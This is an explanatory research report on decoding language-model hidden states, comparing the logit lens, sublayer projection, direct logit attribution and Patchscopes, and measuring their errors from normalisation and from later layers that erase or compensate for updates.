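# Decoding hidden states with vocabulary projection and Patchscopes: how large the errors are and whether using both reduces them

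## What does it mean to decode a hidden state?

Decoding a hidden state means turning one of the vectors that a language model computes on the way to its output into words. The vectors are long (1,600 numbers each in the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019), and nobody can tell what one is about by looking at it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use procedures called decoders, which take a vector and return a word or phrase. One family of decoders compares the vector with the model's output vocabulary. Another method, Patchscopes, inserts the vector into a second run of a model, which then generates a description. Both are approximations, and the size of their error depends on what researchers take the returned word as evidence of.

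*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that take two facts to answer. This report uses one of them as a running example: "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate answer that the prompt doesn't mention, and Ono is the *answer entity*. If a model gets to Ono by way of Lennon, some vector inside it should carry information about Lennon in between, and a good decoder should find that information.

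### From tokens to logits

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). For simplicity, this section treats each of the eight words in the example as one token. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes all eight vectors through a stack of layers. The models that Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. A *hidden state* is the vector at one token position after a given layer, so a 32-layer model produces 256 hidden states for this prompt.

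Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. It cannot use later positions, so the hidden states at "Imagine" depend on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" but not on "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms each position's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing information and MLPs as often doing the factual recall. On that account, an MLP might supply Lennon at "Imagine", and attention would then have to carry Lennon, or something derived from him, to "is", where the model has to produce the answer.

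Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a *sublayer update* and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the *residual stream*. At a single position, after layer k, it is

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

where h₀ is the embedding and aₖ and mₖ are the updates from the attention and MLP sublayers of layer k. Addition does not overwrite anything. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer has written stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. A hidden state is therefore a pile of things, some of them fresh and some of them left over from work that finished several layers ago.

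After the last layer, n, two more operations produce the output. The *final normalisation* rescales the vector to a standard size, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned weight. The *unembedding matrix* W, which has one row per vocabulary token, then turns the result into one score per token, the *logit*:

logits = W · norm(hₙ)

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. In the running example, a model that answers correctly gives the highest logit at "is" to "Yoko", or to the first piece of the name if its vocabulary splits "Yoko" into several tokens.

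Multiplication by W is linear, so multiplying a sum of updates by W gives the same result as multiplying each update separately and adding the results. Normalisation complicates this because its scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations on the ground that neighbouring weights can absorb it, up to a variable scaling.

### The logit lens

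In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed applying this final readout early. Instead of waiting for hₙ, one takes the hidden state after some middle layer and computes

W · norm(hₖ)

This is the *logit lens*. At the last layer, it reproduces the model's actual output. Barez and colleagues describe its result at an earlier layer as what the model would predict if computation stopped there. *Lenses*, a teaching page by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), contrasts it with the older practice of fitting a separate classifier, called a *probe*, to each layer. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to find, the logit lens uses only what the model already has.

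The trick may work because of the residual stream. Each layer adds to a vector that otherwise passes through unchanged, so a direction that stands for a word at the end has some chance of standing for it earlier. This isn't guaranteed. A network could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, with each layer's weights adjusted to match. Its early readings would be gibberish even though no information was missing. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the middle layers often gave sensible guesses that later layers refined. For example, partway through the word "autoregressive", after the fragment "aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" and then, in later layers, "oregressive".

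A later decoder, *sublayer projection*, applies the same two operations to a single update instead of the whole state. Another, Patchscopes, replaces the matrix with a second run of the model.

### Three questions behind one decoded word

Suppose a decoder returns "Lennon" for the hidden state at "Imagine" after layer 10. The word could be an answer to any of three questions, and papers do not always make clear which one.

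A decoded hidden state can be treated as a prediction of the model's next token. By that standard, decoding "Lennon" at "Imagine" is wrong, because the likely next token after "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" is "is", or perhaps a comma.

*What information does the state contain?* Here "Lennon" may well be right, along with other information, such as that the current token is a title, that "performer of" came just before it, and that the phrase is about somebody's spouse. But "contain" needs a limit on how much the decoder may compute. A decoder with its own knowledge of pop music could start from a state that holds only "Imagine" and "performer" and infer Lennon itself. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem for probes. A sufficiently complex probe may be computing a property from the state when it appears to be finding it there.

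*What information do later layers use?* The state at "Imagine" could contain information about Lennon that the model doesn't use because it reaches Ono another way, such as through a direct association between the song and her name. Similarly, after the late layers at the final position, "is", have produced Ono, information about Lennon may remain in the residual stream without being used by later layers. Three descriptions of that hidden state would then be correct: the next output is "Yoko", the content includes both people, and the remaining layers use only Ono.

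These gaps occur in real models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They decoded the hidden states partway through "crookedly", using a relative of the logit lens that first multiplies the state by an averaged linear map approximating the remaining layers. The top word was "orange" across a range of layers and changed to "edly", the next token, only in the final layers. "Orange" is wrong as a prediction of the next token, but it does seem to reflect something in the state, because across many such trials the target concept almost never appeared when the researchers left out the instruction.

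Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* that hidden states can contain information a model doesn't use for its task. They trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where predicting a closing bracket requires finding its matching opener. Every position in such a string has an exact nesting depth, and a probe recovered it from the hidden states with a correlation of 0.67. Erasing the depth direction from those states did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on long-range pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points.

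In a further test, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions do take part in computing where attention goes, so depth was not entirely unused. Barez and colleagues also caution that unchanged behaviour after an erasure does not prove that the model wasn't using the erased information, because it may hold the same information in a second form. Still, the erasure experiment shows that a decoder finding information is not enough to conclude that the model needs it, at least in very small models.

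### False and missed detections

A decoder can be wrong about a hidden state's content in two ways. It makes a *false detection* when it reports content that the state does not hold, and a *missed detection* when it fails to report content that the state does hold.

A decoder can answer the question in the prompt correctly and still make a false detection. Suppose the state at "Imagine" holds Lennon and nothing about his marriage, and the decoder returns "Yoko Ono" because it supplied the fact of the marriage itself. For this reason, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of written explanations of hidden states, separately checks whether each claim in an explanation is true and whether it is grounded in the state.

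Missed detections have a simple geometric source in any readout that relies on the unembedding matrix. Take the choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. The readout decides it by the difference between two logits, which is

(w₁ − w₂) · norm(h)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two tokens' rows in W. If the hidden state separates singular from plural along a direction at right angles to w₁ − w₂, the difference does not register it at all. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents such a case during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved checkpoints. A probe could recover the subject's number from the hidden states before the model's own readout expressed it. The probe learns its direction from labels, while the readout has only w₁ − w₂ to work with.

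So when Lennon does not appear in a decoder's output, the state may lack information about him, or it may encode that information in a form the decoder does not detect.

### Why there is no answer key

Counting these errors requires knowing what the state contains, and for an intermediate state there is usually no independent record of that. At the last layer, the model's own arithmetic determines how the vector affects the output. But training scores only the output and nobody labels the intermediate states, so the model can arrange them in any way that leads to good predictions. The obvious tool for checking a decoder's reading of layer 10 is another decoder. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), whose own readouts diverged from one another, distinguishes reading an activation state from establishing what it means.

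Researchers use substitutes, most commonly an *expected* intermediate answer. For the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues check that the model completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. They discard the question if the model produces Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since either would suggest a shortcut. If the question passes these checks, the hidden state should represent Lennon at some point before the model answers. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) extend this method to five kinds of text task, including misspelled words and the order of operations in arithmetic. They count a success whenever the expected word is among a decoder's ten highest-scoring tokens.

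However, a word can be expected without being represented in the hidden state. A model might treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and never retrieve Lennon, a possibility that Biran and colleagues acknowledge. Even a model that does retrieve him may not represent him at layer 3. A decoder that returns nothing about Lennon there may therefore be right, but it would still get a lower score. This scoring also misses nearly all false detections, because it counts only whether the expected word appears, regardless of what else the decoder returns.

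A probe can also substitute for the key. Because a probe can succeed just by being flexible, researchers train a second one on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Barez and colleagues define this difference as the probe's *selectivity*. High selectivity makes it more plausible that the information is in the state. But a probe is also a decoder, and it too misses some information that is present.

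The cleanest option is to use inputs or models built so that the correct answer is known. The bracket strings meet this condition, since counting brackets gives their depth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* fills slots in a fixed template to make stories and marketplace scenes, so the true content of every state can be computed without a judge. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a planted marker, treats the marker as the true label for whether the model is in a state of "evaluation awareness" (representing its situation as a test), and checks whether existing decoders recover that state. These designs are less realistic, so an error rate from template stories or a specially trained model may not carry over to the Lennon example in an ordinary Llama model.

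Some researchers change the hidden state and watch what happens to the output, which tests how the model uses the state more directly than what the state contains. Others run a second decoder and check whether it agrees with the first. Biran and colleagues suggest that using several techniques, including Patchscopes and sublayer projection, eases the worry that each one is only an approximation. How much it helps depends on whether the two decoders tend to be wrong about the same hidden states, which agreement alone cannot show.

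## What does projecting a sublayer's update onto the vocabulary compute?

To project an update, a researcher multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, usually after some form of normalisation, and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Each score measures how much the update changes a token's logit directly, rather than through later layers. Suppose a late attention sublayer adds an update at the last token of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and "Yoko" ranks first. The update's direct effect then favours "Yoko" over every other token, but this doesn't establish that the sublayer supplied the answer.

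### Splitting a logit into contributions

Let r be the final hidden state hₙ, which is the embedding h₀ plus all the attention and MLP updates, aₖ and mₖ. This sum is exact for the common *pre-norm* design, in which each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalised. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can therefore account for the output by studying what each module writes and adding up the results, without interpreting the stream.

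The next step is to carry the sum through the final normalisation. Llama models use RMSNorm, the root-mean-square version described earlier. Its learned weights are the same for every input, so one can multiply them into the columns of W once and then forget about them. Write s(r) for the divisor, the root mean square of r, and let wₜ be the row of this adjusted W that belongs to token t. The logit of token t is then

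logitₜ = wₜ · r / s(r) = wₜ · h₀ / s(r) + Σₖ wₜ · aₖ / s(r) + Σₖ wₜ · mₖ / s(r)

An update c therefore contributes wₜ · c / s(r). This is positive if the update points along the token's row, negative if the update points against the row, and zero if they are at right angles. The formula is the same for an update from layer 2 as for one from layer 30.

The split can go further. An attention update is a sum over the sublayer's heads, which are separate attention units working in parallel, and each head's output is a sum over the positions it draws from. An MLP update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes, in slightly different notation, as

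m = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b

Each vᵢ is a *value vector*, a learned part of the MLP's second weight matrix, fᵢ is the activation of neuron i on the current input, and b is a constant bias. An MLP typically has four times as many value vectors as the hidden state has entries. Researchers began by studying the projection of each value vector.

### From value vectors to whole updates

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They paired each value vector with a *key*, the weight vector that determines when the neuron activates, and treated the value as a prediction of what follows the key's pattern. If a key responds to "one ship of the", for example, its value should favour "line". To test this, they found the training text that activated each key most strongly and compared its next word with the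 top token of the projected value. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Even in the best layers, though, more than 96% of the value vectors had a different top token.

The same work found that in at least 68% of examples, the top token of a whole MLP update was not the top token of any value vector in that layer. When adding an update changed the stream's top token, the new one was rarely the top token of the update itself. Simple addition can produce this second result. Suppose the stream scores tokens A, B and C at 5, 4.5 and 0, and the update adds 0, 1 and 2. Projecting the update gives C as the top token, but the sums are 5, 5.5 and 2, so B becomes the stream's top token.

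*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) interprets value vectors as promoting a concept instead of predicting a word. If we ignore normalisation, adding fᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies the odds of token t against any other token u by exp(fᵢ(wₜ − wᵤ) · vᵢ). Graduate students looked for themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each vector. For one GPT-2 vector, these included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". In GPT-2, the students could assign 36.7% of the top tokens of value vectors to a concept. For whole MLP updates the figure was 11.8%, and it reached 46% only when they counted function words and punctuation as a concept. Geva and colleagues concluded that the projection of a whole MLP update is not interpretable and that one has to break the update into value vectors first.

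Their best evidence that the projections are meaningful came from an intervention. They picked ten value vectors whose top tokens were words such as "thank", "safe" and "peaceful", and fixed the vectors' activations at a high value while GPT-2 continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The rate of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. Doing the same with ten vectors chosen only because an automatic toxicity filter rated them harmless lowered the rate only to 52.7%. So the words in a value vector's projection help predict the effect of strengthening that vector.

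Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, nevertheless returned to projecting whole updates, and included those from attention. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 completes correctly. When the top token of a sublayer's update at the last position matched the model's final answer, they called this an *extraction event* and took it to mean that the sublayer had retrieved the fact. At least one attention sublayer produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the prompts, and at least one MLP sublayer did for 31.3%. The model has 48 layers, so each type of sublayer had 48 chances per prompt to produce one.

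Geva and colleagues found that, at extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's hidden state. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, the attention figure fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. Both results support their reading that, in GPT-2, the attention sublayer extracts the answer from the subject (here, "Beats Music") rather than copying a token that already ranked first there. The roles of attention and MLPs may differ in other models, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found early MLPs central to recall in GPT-type models and attention more important in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family.

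*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) offers the boldest interpretation. It projects the model's weights, including those of attention, and proposes that a transformer can be viewed as working in the space of vocabulary items throughout. On this view, an attention head is a table of word pairs that shows which words the head writes when it attends to a given word. As evidence, the paper compares the weights of two BERT models (BERT is an earlier Google language model) trained from different random starting points. After projection, each layer of one model tended to match the same layer of the other, whereas the matching looked random without projection.

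One of their results fits the proposal less well. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared for most groups of weights, but not for the MLP value vectors or the attention output weights. Those two groups write to the residual stream, where a vocabulary reading ought to work best. Dar and colleagues call this curious and grant that factors outside the vocabulary may be involved.

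Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used projection to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long document when the question and the answer share no words with the relevant passage. They multiplied each head's output by the correct answer's row of W, and compared the contribution from the relevant passage with that from the rest of the document. They didn't need to interpret the update, because they chose the token themselves and used the projection only to score it. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, the model's score on such questions dropped from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the strongest earlier method lowered it to 0.292.

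On Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling 20 or 50 heads did more damage when a control method chose them by attention weights alone than when the projection chose them. The projection and a causal test also ranked individual heads differently, sharing only two of their top ten heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the heads they selected as a group that matters jointly.

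### The exact direct effect and its approximation

The share wₜ · c / s(r) is exact as bookkeeping. It does not quite tell us what would happen to the logits without the update, because s(r) depends on the whole of r, including c. To find that out, one deletes c from the final sum, keeps every other update exactly as the model computed it, and normalises again. The *direct effect* is the difference:

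DE(c) = W · norm(r) − W · norm(r − c)

*Direct logit attribution*, the usual approximation, skips the second normalisation and reuses the scale that the model computed on its real run. With the learned weights folded into W, it is

DLA(c) = W · c / s(r)

This is the contribution derived above, used here to estimate the effect of removing the update. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give both definitions in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They explain that an approximation is needed because s(r) changes with every input, so the division by s(r) cannot be folded into W.

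The gap appears in a small example with a two-entry hidden state and a two-token vocabulary. Each token's row of W lies along its own axis, so that the normalised entries are the logits. The final state is (4, 3) and the update is (0, 3).

After the update, the hidden state is (4, 3). Its root mean square is √12.5, or 3.54, so the logits are (1.13, 0.85). Direct logit attribution divides the update by the same 3.54, which gives (0, 0.85). According to this approximation, the update raises the second token's logit by 0.85 and doesn't change the first token's.

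The exact effect is the difference between the logits with and without the update. Without it, the state is (4, 0), the root mean square is 2.83, and the logits are (1.41, 0). Subtracting these from the logits with the update, (1.13, 0.85), gives (−0.28, 0.85). The update also lowers the first token's score, although it has no component along that token's row, because it makes the whole vector longer and normalisation then divides everything by a larger number. The update raises the second token's probability from 20% to 43%, whereas direct logit attribution implies a rise from 24% to 43%.

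In general, the two quantities differ by

DE(c) − DLA(c) = W · (r − c) × (1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c))

The error is therefore the scores of everything except the update, multiplied by the change in the inverse scale. It is small when the update barely changes the length of the stream or when the rest of the stream contributes little to the scores of the tokens in question. It can be very large when an update cancels most of what was there. Suppose the rest of the stream is again (4, 0) and the update is (−3, 0.5), which leaves (1, 0.5). Direct logit attribution attributes to the update a drop of 3.79 in the first token's score. The exact drop is 0.15, because normalisation rescales the shortened vector to standard size and restores nearly everything the update removed. Real hidden states have thousands of entries and one update seldom dominates them like this, but Baroni and colleagues still put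 the error at about half the average direct effect for attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

One reason not to always use the exact version is that exact direct effects do not sum to the model's output. In the first example, the remainder (4, 0) has an exact effect of (1.13, −0.57) and the update has one of (−0.28, 0.85). These sum to (0.85, 0.28), but the model's output is (1.13, 0.85). The approximate shares, (1.13, 0) and (0, 0.85), do sum to the output. This makes them suitable for dividing a logit among the sublayers, although measuring what difference a sublayer made still requires removing its update.

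Neither quantity splits a token's probability among the updates, because the same change in logit can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, or from 50% to 88%, depending on the probability the other updates have already given it. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) proposes a way around this for whole layers, which is to apply the final readout to successive hidden states and credit each layer with the change in the token's probability since the previous one. These credits sum exactly to the total change, but some can be negative. In a short example with a small Llama model, one layer's credit for the word "capital" was −0.08, after earlier layers had brought its probability close to 1. Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out whatever a layer contributes through later layers.

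### Normalising the update by itself

Sublayer projection, as Biran and colleagues apply it to two-hop questions, differs from direct logit attribution in one respect. It puts the update through the final normalisation as if it were a complete hidden state:

W · norm(c)

With RMSNorm, this divides c by its own root mean square, s(c), in place of s(r). In the worked example, (0, 3) has a root mean square of 2.12, so the result is (0, 1.41). Some of the earlier work used no normalisation at all. The extraction events of 2023, for instance, came from multiplying the raw update by the output matrix. The four calculations give these scores for the same update:

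| Calculation | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw product, W · c | 0 | 3 |
| Direct logit attribution, W · c / s(r) | 0 | 0.85 |
| Sublayer projection, W · norm(c) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Exact direct effect | −0.28 | 0.85 |

The first three rows are the same vector at different lengths. Dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order, so with RMSNorm and no bias, all three rows rank the tokens identically. (For the raw product, this requires that the learned weights are already folded into W.) The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect a test of whether a given token ranks first, at least in Llama models. It does change the probabilities. After softmax, the second token gets 70% in the second row and 80% in the third.

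But sublayer projection discards the size of the update. An update of (0, 0.003) would also produce (0, 1.41), though it adds less than a thousandth to the second token's actual logit. Even a sublayer that writes almost nothing has a top token, and normalising by s(c) makes the projected logits of weak updates as large as those of strong ones.

LayerNorm, the older scheme that GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, complicates the ranking. It subtracts the average of the entries before dividing, then adds a learned bias. The subtraction is linear and folds into W. The bias gives every token a fixed score that does not depend on the update, and normalising an update by itself adds that score to the projection. Suppose an update scores token A at 2 and token B at 1 before division, and the bias adds 0.8 to B's score and nothing to A's. If s(c) is 2, the projection gives 1 for A and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3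 for B. B ranks first although the update favours A, and the bias adds the same 0.8 to B's score in the projection of every other update in the model.

Geva and colleagues tested how much LayerNorm affects the projections of GPT-2's value vectors by comparing the top 30 tokens with and without it. On average, 64.5% of the tokens that appeared in either list appeared in both, compared with roughly none for random vectors. They took this as a sign that the concepts stay the same. That seems fair if a reader is looking for a theme among the 30 tokens, but the overlap is less reassuring for a test that depends on the single top token.

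Dar and colleagues justify ignoring normalisation by arguing that it changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. This is true of RMSNorm with its weights folded in, which is why the ranking does not change, but it is not true of LayerNorm with a bias. Even a change in magnitude alone alters the scores of the other tokens, as with the −0.28 in the example. In their experiments, they projected weights without normalisation but applied it to hidden states, because the results were easier to interpret.

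### What the projection leaves out

The worked example covers only the final normalisation, but every sublayer also normalises the stream before reading it. A large update in layer 5 therefore shrinks everything else that later sublayers receive. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component affects almost every later component through this scaling. The exact direct effect accounts for only the last of these rescalings.

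The sum for r includes only updates at one position. An MLP that writes Lennon into the stream at "Imagine" therefore has no direct effect on the logits at "is", and can affect them only if a later attention sublayer carries the information across. Such updates may still be essential. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the updates of ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at the subject position, the share of subject-related words in the top 50 tokens of that position's later hidden state dropped by about 88%. Feeding attention early versions of the subject's hidden state instead of later ones cut the extraction rate by up to half.

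Later attention can also cancel an update at the same position. If one sublayer adds 4 to the logit of "Yoko" and a later one subtracts 4, projecting the first update shows a large increase for "Yoko" that is absent from the output.

*Later MLPs.* Suppose attention does bring information about Lennon to the final position, and an MLP three layers later uses it to produce "Ono". The projection of the attention update might show "John" and nothing resembling "Yoko". The update's direct effect on the answer could be zero or even negative, yet the model might fail without it. Gema and colleagues use the term *direct-path assumption* for the premise that influence through later sublayers is small, and note that it is more accurate near the output. An update from the last layer passes through at most one more sublayer, while one from layer 3 of an 80-layer model passes through more than 150.

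This is why the projection of an early update is hard to interpret, even though it exactly computes the update's direct effect on the logits. Reading the same scores as the update's *content* assumes that early layers encode information in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. Geva and colleagues called that assumption naive when they introduced the method, and suggested that lower layers may work in a different space.

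*Content without a single-token name.* The projection can return only items in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary splits "Washington", the top token may be "Wash", which also fits several other words. "John" could refer to Lennon or to many other people. Some content, such as the instruction to close a bracket, has no name at all. A vector's top tokens can also fail to show what the vector does. Geva and colleagues found value vectors in the upper layers of GPT-2 whose projections consist of rare words that the model hardly ever outputs. These vectors seem to leave the top tokens of the model's existing prediction unchanged.

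## How large is the projection error, and can a fitted map remove it?

A sublayer projection ignores how an update changes the scale of the final normalisation and what later layers compute. The normalisation error is easier to measure because it depends only on the final hidden state and the update. The error from later layers can be larger. Researchers have tried to reduce it with fitted maps, which translate a vector from an early layer into the form that the unembedding matrix decodes.

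### The normalisation error in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues arrived at their estimate of this error by running GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each attention head, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, both exactly (DE) and by direct logit attribution (DLA). Their error measure is

error = mean |DLA − DE| / mean |DE|

For instance, the exact effects in three cases might be 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the estimates 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The mean absolute error is then 0.1 and the mean absolute effect is 0.2, so the measure is 50%. For GPT-2 Small, it was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

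The error can be this large even though one head barely changes the length of the stream, because the change in scale multiplies the scores of everything else in the stream. Those scores can be much larger than the head's own contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to the correct token's logit, the rest of the stream contributes 15, and removing the head changes the scale by 0.3%. Direct logit attribution then misses 15 × 0.003 = 0.045, nearly half of the head's contribution.

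The same example shows why 49% may overstate the problem. A competing token with a logit of 14 shifts by 0.042 for the same reason, so the difference between the two logits changes by only 0.003. Probabilities depend on such differences, but Baroni and colleagues scored single logits, so their figure includes shifts that nearly cancel in comparisons between tokens. The figure also measures error in the size of an effect, not the share of a projection's top tokens that are wrong.

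To confirm the cause, they removed LayerNorm from the model by replacing the standard deviation it computes for each input with a fixed average. They did this one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model between steps so that it could adapt. The resulting model's error was 0%, and it had to be, because the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. A control model fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm in place had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not remove the error.

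The 0% therefore covers only the normalisation error. DE and DLA both hold every later sublayer fixed, so comparing them cannot show whether later layers react.

Removing LayerNorm also changes the model being studied. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that shift all logits by about the same amount. A uniform shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons appear to do nothing when projected. But they also increase the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks the differences between logits and the model becomes less confident. This is their whole function, and the projection leaves it out. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of three of these neurons at their averages, the original model's predictions got worse, but the model without LayerNorm was unaffected.

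### When later layers erase an update or compensate for its loss

The *total effect* of an update includes the changes it causes in later layers. Researchers measure it by replacing the update during a run, letting all later layers recompute, and comparing the output with the original. The total effect can differ from the direct effect in size and even in sign.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe an attention head whose direct effect is almost entirely misleading. They studied a four-layer model with the same general design as GPT-2. To find out how much of a head's output b is still present in a later stream a, they calculated

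projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if the stream still holds all of b and 0 if it holds none. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of that first-layer head's output. When the researchers hid that output from the later heads, most of the erasure stopped, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. Such erasure may happen because the stream has limited room and clearing old content makes space for new.

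Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens that the first-layer head's output happens to favour, such as "bottom", and wrote prompts on which those tokens were correct, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Direct logit attribution gives the head a high score for raising "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed about the same when they gave the head input from 300 unrelated texts. The same test severely affected the scores of other heads that had scored high on these prompts. The first-layer head seems to write in roughly the same direction whatever the text, and later heads seem to remove most of that output.

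All the contributions still add up to the correct logit here. The error comes from reading one update alone, as sublayer projection does. Janiak and colleagues studied a single head in a small model, so their result shows that this error can happen, but not how often.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of each attention sublayer at the last position with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top token. For most prompts and layers, this reduced the logit by less than the direct effect predicts, even though it also deprived later layers of their usual input.

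Later sublayers made up for the loss in two ways. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less when an attention sublayer that promoted the token was missing. For middle-layer updates, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so replacing an update with a direct effect of 2 would lower the final logit by only about 0.6.

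The mismatch varied with depth. Early attention sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so their projections gave little sign of their importance. The effects of the last few sublayers were almost entirely direct, because few later layers were left to process their output.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate erasure from self-repair. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is an early contribution and f is the later reaction. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and takes x's original value when x is removed. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases. The projection of x is misleading about the normal run only under erasure, because x then never reaches the output. Under self-repair, x supplies the answer, and the removal experiment underestimates its contribution. A gap between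 direct and total effects therefore doesn't always mean the projection is wrong.

Several later papers bear on which of the two is more common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. Typically, this neuron was already lowering the token's logit before the removal and lowered it less afterwards. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more broadly that apparent self-repair is opposition that already exists in the intact model. If that is generally true, the direct effects of many updates overstate their net effect on the output even in the intact model.

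Removing the normalisation error would not solve this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested a method for finding the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 Small when other heads are missing. With every LayerNorm divisor fixed at its value from the intact run, the method separated known backup heads from other heads slightly better, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also counts normalisation separately from the responses of later components. The direct contribution of ten heads to the answer fell by 1.70 logits when their weights were stored at low precision, but the output fell by only 0.54.

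### What a linear map could correct

Gema and colleagues divide the error in a head's projected score into three parts. The final normalisation rescales the scores at a given step without changing their ranking. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what the head wrote, so the projection may underestimate its effect or get the sign wrong. A later MLP can also change the head's output into something else, such as turning information about Lennon into "Yoko".

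They argue that a learned linear map could in principle correct the errors from normalisation and attention, because both act linearly on the update. They think no linear readout can correct the error from MLPs, because it is non-linear.

A fitted map may fall short in practice because it is the same for every prompt, while the normalisation scale and the attention weights change with the input. A fixed map should work well for the erasure that Janiak and colleagues found, since the later heads remove about the same share of the same vector each time. But if a later head fully cancels an update on half of all prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the best a fixed map can do is halve the update everywhere, which is wrong on every prompt.

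McGrath and colleagues found that the reactions they measured, including those of late MLPs, were approximately linear, so a map could also correct for the linear part of what MLPs do. The type of sublayer is therefore only a rough guide to how much a map can correct. A fixed linear map can correct for the part of the later computation that is linear and stays the same across contexts.

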